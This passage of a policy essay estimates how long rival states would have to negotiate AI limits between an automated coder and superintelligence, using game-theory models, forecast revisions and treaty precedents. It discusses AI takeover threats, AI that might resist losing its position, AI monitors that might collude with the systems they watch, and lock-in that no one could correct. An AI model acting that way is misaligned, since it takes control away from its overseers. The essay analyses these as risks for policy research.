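*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction, that relies on such attacks. A state that tries to gain AI dominance on its own should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, at first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none gains much by racing, and all have longer to negotiate.

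The threat works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. Well-placed spies could learn some of this. But in a software intelligence explosion, a government that waited for proof could act too late, while acting on suspicion could start a conflict over a harmless project.

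In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller considers how a leader could avert such attacks. The leader can harden or hide its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals, for instance by sharing technology. But rivals might attack sooner if they saw the leader's defences going up. It is hard to credibly threaten retaliation for cyberattacks or assassinations when nobody can prove who ordered them. And reassurance again faces the commitment problem.

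Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. In the same volume, James Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming nuclear strike possible. A government could still attack if it wrongly feared such a strike.

A limited attack could escalate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that a rival might gamble on a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a tactical nuclear weapon, hoping that the United States would not respond with full force. The paper cites a war game about an AI race in which the trailing countries regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

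Sabotage could lengthen the window or close it. A covert attack that set the leader back by a year would give negotiators another year. But if the leader traced the attack, talks might stop for much longer than a year.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating.

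If rivals understand what is at stake, they will treat the leader's project as a threat to their survival. The leader gains little if rivals can keep pace by stealing the technology, and if they can't, they have a reason to attack. The advantage would also have to appear very quickly, since rivals would have time to match or interrupt a slow advance. But that speed would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Even a country that avoided war and kept control of its AI might lose its democracy to the few people in charge of the system.

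Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine, so even weak inspections could give it enough assurance.

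In another example from the same paper, restraint requires much more trust. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the American government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. Whether rivals can reach that level of trust in time depends on how well they can inspect each other.

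Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which are easy to see. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make the project harder to spot. A software intelligence explosion would produce more efficient algorithms.

### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when restraint is stable. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

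(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The first country to reach AGI gains A, and the other gains B. A careful country has probability x of still getting there first against one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 2.4. The table shows what a country can expect at two levels of shared cost.

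| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| It is careful alone | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by accelerating, although both would be better off if neither did. When the cost is 3, neither country gains by accelerating if the other is careful, but both will still accelerate if each expects the other to.

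A decisive military advantage makes a race more dangerous, which increases c, but it also makes winning more valuable, which increases A − B. By the same inequality, Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing is self-defeating holds only if the danger grows enough to outweigh the value of winning.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose a strategy and stick to it over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, each country earns C per round if both are careful, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. Restraint is stable if

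((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) × (1 − p)/p < C − F

where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With a shared cost of 1, the first bracket is 1.4. If careful development earns 0.3 more per round than accelerating alone, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 18 percent. An agreement that suits both countries while AGI is distant could therefore collapse when it seems close, before anyone has built it. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance constant, though, so the model compares separate situations and doesn't follow one agreement over time.

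The example also assumes that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. AI companies that earn more by releasing stronger models sooner would probably dispute this. If countries can change strategy and detect when the other accelerates, restraint may survive even when accelerating brings greater benefits for a while, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does.

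### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman varied the information in a 2013 model of competing teams. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care lowers the chance of disaster but slows the team down, and the team with the highest skill minus care wins. In this model, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

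For example, suppose two teams are competing, skill and care both run from 0 to 1, every level of skill is equally likely, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both skill levels, the leader chooses a care level equal to its lead in skill. That lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67 percent. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but leaders in close races take so little care that the average risk is higher.

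Uncertainty about the winner can also make agreement easier. If two states each think they have an even chance of winning, an equal split gives each as much as it would expect to get, on average, by competing. Once one knows its chance is 90 percent, it will demand about 90 percent of the benefits. The visible American advantage in chips has already removed some of this uncertainty. But nobody yet knows whether today's leader will stay ahead through a takeoff, so an equal bargain may be easier to reach now than after the automated coder arrives.

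Too little information is dangerous as well, because rivals who misjudge each other's strength may both expect to win a fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that openness about AI capabilities probably lowers the risk of war, but warns that a government could be alarmed by what it learns. Powell's account of the 1930s shows how this can happen. Britain made concessions to Germany while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it became more certain, it became more willing to fight, because it concluded that no acceptable offer would satisfy him.

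Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay of the RAND and Perry World House collection, considers prolonged uncertainty the main danger. Before AGI arrives, governments can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this with the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would end the uncertainty sooner. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

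The comparison fits poorly because those crises came after the atomic bomb existed. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can follow each other's progress through test results and the scale of computing. If Kokotajlo is right to expect the automated coder in mid-2028, the uncertain period may still be short. Anthropic's redactions also make it doubtful that governments can follow each other's progress this way.

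Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because competition makes companies cut corners. He reports that AI companies now give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also let them relax their safeguards if competitors do.

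Powell's condition gives another reason to doubt that a faster race is safer. A faster race shortens the period of uncertainty, which reduces one of Fearon's two causes of war, but it also makes power shift more quickly, which worsens the other. Kreps's approach would be safest if AGI strengthened every major power at about the same time.

### A seizure of power inside the leading country

Katzke and Futerman warn that the people who control a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as that country would have over its rivals. This group might belong to a company, a government project or a security agency. An AI system that simply obeys its operators would not refuse an illegal order, as soldiers can. A race makes a coup by this group easier because the project has to move quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

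Taking over one country requires much less power than dominating the world, so it could happen while other states still had enough nuclear weapons to defend themselves. If Christiano is right that a government would probably stop a company that tried to take over alone, people who already hold office may be the greater risk.

Such a coup wouldn't necessarily end bargaining between states. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, yet it signed arms control treaties. But rulers who depended on AI to stay in power would have little reason to accept limits on it, because they could then lose power at home. Powell describes a related problem in which domestic factions that can't commit to sharing power cause an international conflict that a united country would have avoided. If the new rulers could not be removed, the window would close at once for the country's own citizens, who would lose any say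 in what their government agreed to.

Inspections between countries would not prevent this, because a government could keep every promise to its rivals and still use its AI against its own people. Katzke and Futerman think AI would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. They doubt anyone could work out those principles properly during a race, and suggest that superintelligence may be incompatible with democracy however carefully people design it.

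### AI systems with lasting authority

Governments could also lose the chance to agree by handing decisions to AI one at a time. If a rival's AI can plan and launch an attack within seconds, a commander who waits for human approval is at a disadvantage and may let AI choose the response. The same pressure applies to running an economy or an intelligence service. After some years, officials may no longer know how to do the work themselves, and switching the AI off would leave the country exposed. Its government could still sign a treaty limiting the AI, but could not carry it out.

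Kreps wants AI to advise leaders on deterrence and diplomacy, but acknowledges that its errors could build up if leaders trusted it too much. Leaders can ignore advice more easily than they can take back authority, but if they always follow the advice, they have given up much of the decision. The danger is greater if the AI has goals of its own. Katzke and Futerman explain that an AI can learn goals its developers didn't intend, and because power is useful for almost any goal, it might resist losing its position.

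Giving AI lasting authority might also solve the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. It also suggests better lie detection, which could show that leaders mean what they sign but couldn't bind their successors. An AI could bind them, but rivals would believe the guarantee only if no future government could retrain or replace the AI. The most reliable way to hold a much stronger state to its word may therefore be a form of lock-in, in which nobody could correct the AI if its goals turned out to be wrong or the treaty unfair.

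## Why estimates of the whole window differ

Adding up published estimates for each part gives a window of zero to more than 12 years after the automated coder arrives. Two assumptions account for most of that range: how long AI takes to go from automated coder to superintelligence, and how long the owner of a superintelligence would then need to dominate its rivals. Some of the disagreement arises only because people measure to different end points. The rest is harder to resolve, and the forecasts have been unstable. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later after correcting errors that had made them too early. Less than a year later, it reversed most of that change in response to new evidence.

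### Adding up the parts

The totals below are original arithmetic on other people's estimates, and no forecaster has endorsed them. They start at the automated coder and use Lifland's odds from December 2025 for the time from there to superintelligence. They then add a delay before the owner of the superintelligence can dominate everyone else:

- No delay. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats true superintelligence as decisive in the way that nuclear weapons would be if only one country had them.
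- Two years. This is the low end of Pimpale's estimate for overcoming a nuclear deterrent.
- Ten years. This is about the average time that a self-reinforcing lead takes to produce a hundredfold income gap in RAND's model, although that gap is economic and need not bring military control.

Finally, the totals are reduced by a year because bargaining can fail before anyone is dominant. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and China considers striking American data centres while it still can. Nobody has estimated how much earlier talks would break down, so the one year is an assumption.

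| From automated coder to superintelligence | Lifland's odds | Window with no delay | Window with a 2-year delay | Window with a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 30% | None | 1 to 2 years | 9 to 10 years |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | Up to 2 years | 2 to 4 years | 10 to 12 years |
| Over 3 years | 40% | Over 2 years | Over 4 years | Over 12 years |

If superintelligence brings dominance at once, there is a 60 percent chance that the window lasts two years or less, including a 30 percent chance that there is no window. If dominance takes another ten years, the window lasts at least nine years even with the fastest takeoff. Nobody has published odds for the three delays, so the table doesn't yield a single expected length.

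Lifland's odds may also be too cautious by now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028. It also forecast the superhuman AI researcher only in 2027, so these two forecasts together suggest a faster takeoff than Lifland had in mind a year earlier. A faster takeoff would put more weight on the top row of the table without changing the lengths in the table.

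### Changing one assumption at a time

A middle case assumes a two-year takeoff, which is close to Lifland's median, a two-year delay, and talks that fail a year early. The window is then three years. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value that shortens the window | Window | Value that lengthens the window | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 6 months | 1.5 years | 10 years | 11 years |
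| Delay before dominance | None | 1 year | 10 years | 11 years |
| When bargaining fails | 3 years early | 1 year | Not early | 4 years |
| When the window opens | 1 year after the automated coder | 2 years | 2 years before the automated coder | 5 years |

The delay has the largest effect, slightly ahead of takeoff. The two are close partly because ten years is the highest value for both. The delay clearly matters more if takeoff is fast. If takeoff lasts less than three years, which Lifland considers 60 percent likely, its exact speed can change the total by at most three years, while the delay can change it by ten. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would therefore learn more about the length of the window from studying submarines and missile defence than from better estimating the returns to software research.

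Changing the opening date affects the total less than one might expect. The two extra years in the last row run roughly from mid-2026, when AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, to mid-2028, the date Kokotajlo forecast in April for the automated coder. They would be more useful than two extra years at the end, because neither side would yet be close to dominance.

### Why the parts depend on one another

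Simply adding the parts of the window treats them as independent. In the AI Futures model, an early automated coder tends to come with a fast takeoff. According to the AI Futures Project, this is partly because some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, and partly because the forecasters correlated two inputs, so that when AI improves quickly at coding in a run, it tends to improve quickly at research taste too. The pattern is therefore partly an assumption and shouldn't count as independent evidence that an early start means a short window.

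Kokotajlo suspects that a later takeoff could be faster, partly because companies would have more chips by then. He also thinks so because he expects the first working methods to waste a lot of computing power, which would leave room for quick gains in efficiency.

The uncertainty in a window counted from today depends heavily on whether early arrival of the automated coder goes with fast or slow takeoff. Suppose the automated coder is either one or six years away, and takeoff then lasts either six months or five years. If early arrival goes with fast takeoff and late arrival with slow, superintelligence comes in either 1.5 or 11 years. If early arrival goes with slow takeoff and late arrival with fast, it comes in either 6 or 6.5 years, a range of only six months.

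The delay before dominance probably also depends on takeoff speed, because a fast takeoff gives followers less time to copy the leader or build countermeasures. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that takeoff is too fast to leave any window before superintelligence, and a 30 percent chance that superintelligence brings dominance at once. If the two are independent, the chance of having no window at all is 30 percent of 30 percent, or 9 percent. If they always occur together, the chance is 30 percent.

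The year subtracted for early failure also depends on how long a rival expects its nuclear weapons to protect it. A rival that expects another decade of protection has less reason to strike before superintelligence arrives.

### Four sources of disagreement

Estimates differ partly because people choose different events to mark the end of the window, and the same person can give very different odds for each event. After METR's report on Anthropic, thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but considered it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity would pass the point of no return that year.

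The most alarming figures of November 2026 also concern loss of control. Thezvi quotes Lifland as "very worried" that humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months, though this was a worry rather than a median forecast. Thezvi also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Estimates of when the window ends could differ by many years depending on which meaning is used.

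**Different parameter values.** In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, although both used the AI Futures model. Some of that gap is personal judgement, but changing the inputs alone can produce much larger gaps. In Kwa's research note for METR, changing a single parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling in the length of the coding tasks AI can complete is easier than the last. Kwa thinks task length is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

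Kokotajlo ran a similar test in December 2025. When he assumed that task length would merely keep doubling at a steady rate, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Assuming a steady doubling every four months, as in the most recent data, the date was 2030.

Models with different structures can produce different dates from the same new evidence. In November Lifland and colleagues took the AI Futures model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was how they interpreted METR's result. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. A simpler method, which extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, gave July or September. Its dates are later mainly because it leaves out further acceleration from automation, and because the selected futures usually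 start with better research taste.

The estimates differ more when the models behind them differ more. An extrapolation from Anthropic staff's own reports of how much AI raises their productivity gave mid-2028, while Kwa's model, which predates the new evidence, put 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032.

Estimates differ partly because forecasters trust their models to different degrees. In December 2025 the AI Futures model, with Lifland's inputs, put the automated coder in late 2030, but his own median was mid-2032. He added time mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet and for possible shortages of training data. According to the AI Futures Project, in August 2026 Brendan Halstead judged his model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and cut it to 60 percent. Kokotajlo largely accepted his own model's date and moved it one month earlier.

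Someone who distrusts simulations can instead compare events with a written scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the takeoff, which takes up all of 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent, which would shorten the takeoff from about 18 months to 16. But this method assumes that events will follow the scenario's sequence.

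In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the data behind most of these forecasts. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply.

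### How far the forecasts have moved

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report. Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, and put its arrival in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of her assumptions held up well, but that her conclusion now looks about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project found that with newer data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

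The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have moved in both directions. Its model for *AI 2027* had put the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how the trend in task length continued. The December 2025 model, with Lifland's inputs, put it in December 2031. The difference is between three and five years, and the forecasters attributed more of the shift in their views to better modelling than to new evidence. They traced the full five years to four changes:

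| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years later |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power | About 1 year later |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly the trend in task length | About 1 year later |

Part of the first change corrected mistakes. The old model contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before the milestone. It also assumed, without the forecasters noticing, that software never becomes harder to improve. In that model, AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the growth of software efficiency forever.

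New evidence then moved the dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had thought. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. At one doubling every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

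The largest revision came in November, after METR's report. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and all the forecasters involved now think it will probably arrive then if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

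A surprise this large could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is too high. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2, as Greenblatt expected. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the benchmark index may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make today's pace look faster. It also reports METR's caveat that further automation could speed up progress more than its figure suggests. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They acknowledge possible errors in the modelling but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

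The new date is close to that of the uncorrected 2025 model, but this doesn't vindicate the model, because its early date depended partly on known mistakes. Fixing real errors can move a forecast further from the date that later evidence supports. Because forecasts have shifted by two to five years in either direction within two years, a difference of a year or two between them is weak evidence about which is better.

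### Observations that could separate the models

Repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies would help most. Kokotajlo wanted a good study of coding every six months. Kwa suggested controlled trials, surveys of staff, giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, and counting how many kinds of work AI takes over each year. Continued acceleration in automation would support the AI Futures model, while a slowdown as the remaining tasks get harder would support Kwa's model.

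One more estimate of how much AI speeds up progress may not show whether the speed-up is growing steadily or accelerating. In one version of the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November. If the speed-up rises by the same amount again, it will be 2.2-fold by May 2027. If the part above 1 grows by the same proportion again, it will be about 3.5-fold. An estimate as uncertain as METR's could be consistent with both figures, and half a year would have passed by then.

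Comparable data from several companies would also help settle Naam's dispute with the forecasters. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, while METR's comes from Anthropic, which Naam says hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Both sides could be right if Anthropic is moving faster, or if AI speeds up research a great deal but still fails at long, messy tasks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the company plans to publish its own analysis of its pace, but its reasons for redacting METR's evidence would apply to that report too. The redactions include METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. METR saw no major obstacle for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the work and has little confidence in that conclusion.

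Revenue is easier to observe. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he would expect AI sooner if the industry's revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. Revenue is better evidence of when the automated coder will arrive than of what happens afterwards.

One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters told a reader that another year of evidence should reduce uncertainty on average, but could increase it if progress looked slower. Growth in computing power and staff is likely to slow in later years, so a forecast that moves later also spreads over more years.

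### Observations that would come too late

Some of the most useful measurements may not be available in time. Kokotajlo feared that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up measuring task length, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Forecasters might then not be able to tell steady growth from the sudden rise that some of them expect shortly before the automated coder.

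Until AI does all the research, nobody can observe whether progress will keep accelerating once it does. In December, Kokotajlo expected hardly any evidence on takeoff speed during the following year, and thought that arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the inputs. METR's report has since provided some evidence, but it covers a period when people still direct the work.

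Researchers can rule out some routes from superintelligence to dominance by studying sensors, missile defence and the copying of technology today. They can't test routes that they have missed but a superintelligence would find. A rival's willingness to strike first, or to keep a promise once it is stronger, is equally hard to measure in advance, because a government that planned to break its word would have good reason to act trustworthy until it did.

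## What each length implies for building institutions

If the coordination window lasts only a few months, rivals can use little beyond what they prepared in advance. One to three years could be enough for a narrow deal between a few states, and three to ten years could allow a treaty with inspectors and a permanent body to run it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which suits even a short window. They didn't say publicly what would count as an incident.

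Governments would have to start building a permanent body much earlier. Suppose it takes four years and the automated coder arrives in mid-2030, as Eli Lifland forecast in April. If work starts now, the body has at least a 70 percent chance of being ready before superintelligence, compared with at most 40 percent if governments wait for the automated coder.

### How long agreements have taken

Past agreements give a rough idea of what fits into each length:

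| Window | What rivals could finish | Precedent | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | A hotline, agreed triggers, a text that already exists in draft | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | 10 months from the Cuban missile crisis to the first working line |
| 1 to 3 years | A narrow deal between a few states | SALT I, 1972 | 2.5 years of talks |
| 3 to 10 years | A verified treaty and a standing body | INF Treaty, 1987 | 6.5 years from the first talks to entry into force |
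| Over 10 years | Broad rules that members revise as they learn | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Five amendments by 2016 |

The hotline was quick to set up because it was simple and neither government had to give anything up. Rivals can finish a more ambitious agreement in months only if they have already done the hard work. American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks in July 1963, but their governments had been discussing a ban since 1958. For AI, that work could include drafting a treaty, as Scher and colleagues have done, and agreeing on thresholds for automated research, like those IFP proposes, before anyone crosses one.

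SALT I froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. It did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to fit many of their missiles with several. A quick AI deal would probably also restrict whatever is easiest to count, such as large data centres. Algorithms would keep improving, so the deal might do little to slow a software intelligence explosion unless research turns out to need many more chips.

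The INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, went further. Inspectors visited missile bases, and each country kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The six and a half years include more than a year without talks after the Soviet Union walked out. The two sides signed less than three years after talks resumed in March 1985, so determined governments might be able to conclude a verified treaty in a time near the short end of the three-to-ten-year range.

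With more time, a treaty can start out too weak and still succeed. The Montreal Protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out as the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved. They could also start with a weak AI treaty and strengthen it later if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform society.

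All four precedents are successes, so they make agreement look faster and more likely than it is. States spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. If superintelligence brings dominance at once, Lifland's odds imply a 60 percent chance that the window closes within three years of the automated coder's arrival. A leader that paused alone could add some months, but probably not enough to negotiate a treaty like INF.

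### The value of starting early

Four years is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to set up a new international body. President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957, a little over three and a half years later. The agency's board did not approve its first inspection rules until 1961.

If work starts at the end of 2026, the body is ready at the end of 2030, about six months after Lifland's mid-2030 date for the automated coder. The chance that superintelligence arrives in those six months can't exceed the 30 percent he gave for the whole first year, so the body has at least a 70 percent chance of being ready before it does.

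If governments wait for the automated coder before starting to build the body, it will be ready in mid-2034. That will be before superintelligence only if superintelligence arrives more than four years after the automated coder. Lifland gave a 40 percent chance that this gap will be longer than three years, so the chance that it will be longer than four is at most 40 percent.

This calculation treats a median date as certain, although Lifland thought the milestone was as likely to come before mid-2030 as after it. The table shows the same calculation for other dates.

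| Automated coder arrives | Body begun at the end of 2026 is ready | Chance that it precedes superintelligence | Chance if work begins with the automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3 years after | 40% | At most 40% |
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April) | 2.5 years after | 40 to 70% | At most 40% |
| Mid-2030 (Lifland, April) | 6 months after | At least 70% | At most 40% |
| Mid-2032 | 18 months before | 100% | At most 40% |

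Starting early is never worse than starting late, and it helps most if the automated coder is several years away. But in November Lifland and colleagues moved their median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, to 2027. If they are right, the automated coder will probably arrive before the date in the top row. The percentages in the upper rows may also be too high, because early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff in the AI Futures model.

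If the milestone is that close, governments gain more by shortening the four years of work than by merely starting it. Much of the work doesn't require a treaty. One country, or a group of universities, could train inspectors, test ways of counting chips and draft procedures. If this left only one year of work after the automated coder arrived, the chance of finishing before superintelligence would be 70 percent instead of at most 40. Sytsma found that followers gain more from acting early than from acting forcefully, which also supports preparation, though the finding comes from a model of economic denial, not of treaties.

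### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to describe a deal that would lengthen the window. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's forecasters expect AI to dominate the 2028 American presidential election and hope that the new administration will adopt the plan in 2029.

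The delay depends on control of chips. The two countries jointly supervise existing chips and new production, and both know where large concentrations of chips are. Permitted AI research continues under strict regulation, and both sides can see all of it. Millions of AI systems reach roughly the level of top human experts, but the governments hold back anything far more capable until 2040. They also limit robot production. Monitors watch how people use the expert-level systems so that nobody can secretly use them to build a stronger one.

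A secret project would be hard to hide and would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. The forecasters give it around a 10 percent chance of building AI better than top experts at virtually every task before 2040 without anyone noticing. They think the deal has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or badly degrading in that time. By these estimates, politics is a much bigger threat to the plan than secret cheating.

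The forecasters allow this much progress partly because they think a complete shutdown would be even less stable. Under Plan A, the public gets something in return for restraint, since world output still grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s and Americans receive a growing share of the gains as a dividend. Supporters of a shutdown answer that expert-level AI is already too dangerous to run in such numbers.

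One critic doubts that the capability limit could hold. He expects that with millions of expert-level systems at work, people would lose control within a few years, however closely they regulated research. The forecasters rely on monitoring, some of it by other AI systems. Monitoring works only if the monitors are competent and do not collude with the systems they watch.

Tom Davidson worries that if the deal fails after several years, chips will have accumulated and the takeoff that follows could be much faster than the one the deal prevented. Plan A would address this risk with a form of deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. The forecasters themselves consider collapse about as likely as not, so there is a good chance this untested safeguard would be needed.

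The two governments may also be unable to agree on terms. Some critics expect China to reject any deal that keeps it behind the United States, and the United States to reject any deal that doesn't. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that linking AI policy with China policy would require political leaders to accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence. The reader also asks why an American government that accepted this wouldn't take over the AI companies, since it has the legal powers to do so and voters might approve.

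The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, calls the plan selectively optimistic. He finds it hard to tell which events are goals and which are included only for realism. The plan's defenders reply that any good outcome now requires several unlikely events, and that Covid lockdowns also seemed impossible until governments imposed them.

A deal in 2029 made sense when the forecasters expected superintelligence in 2030. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the governments would have to make the deal about two years sooner, before the election that is supposed to create support for it.

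### The US–China dialogue

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel.

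The U.S. and China didn't settle on a name for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which uses President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one, which uses "AI". More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

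The governments also disagree about where any wider rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts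 to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

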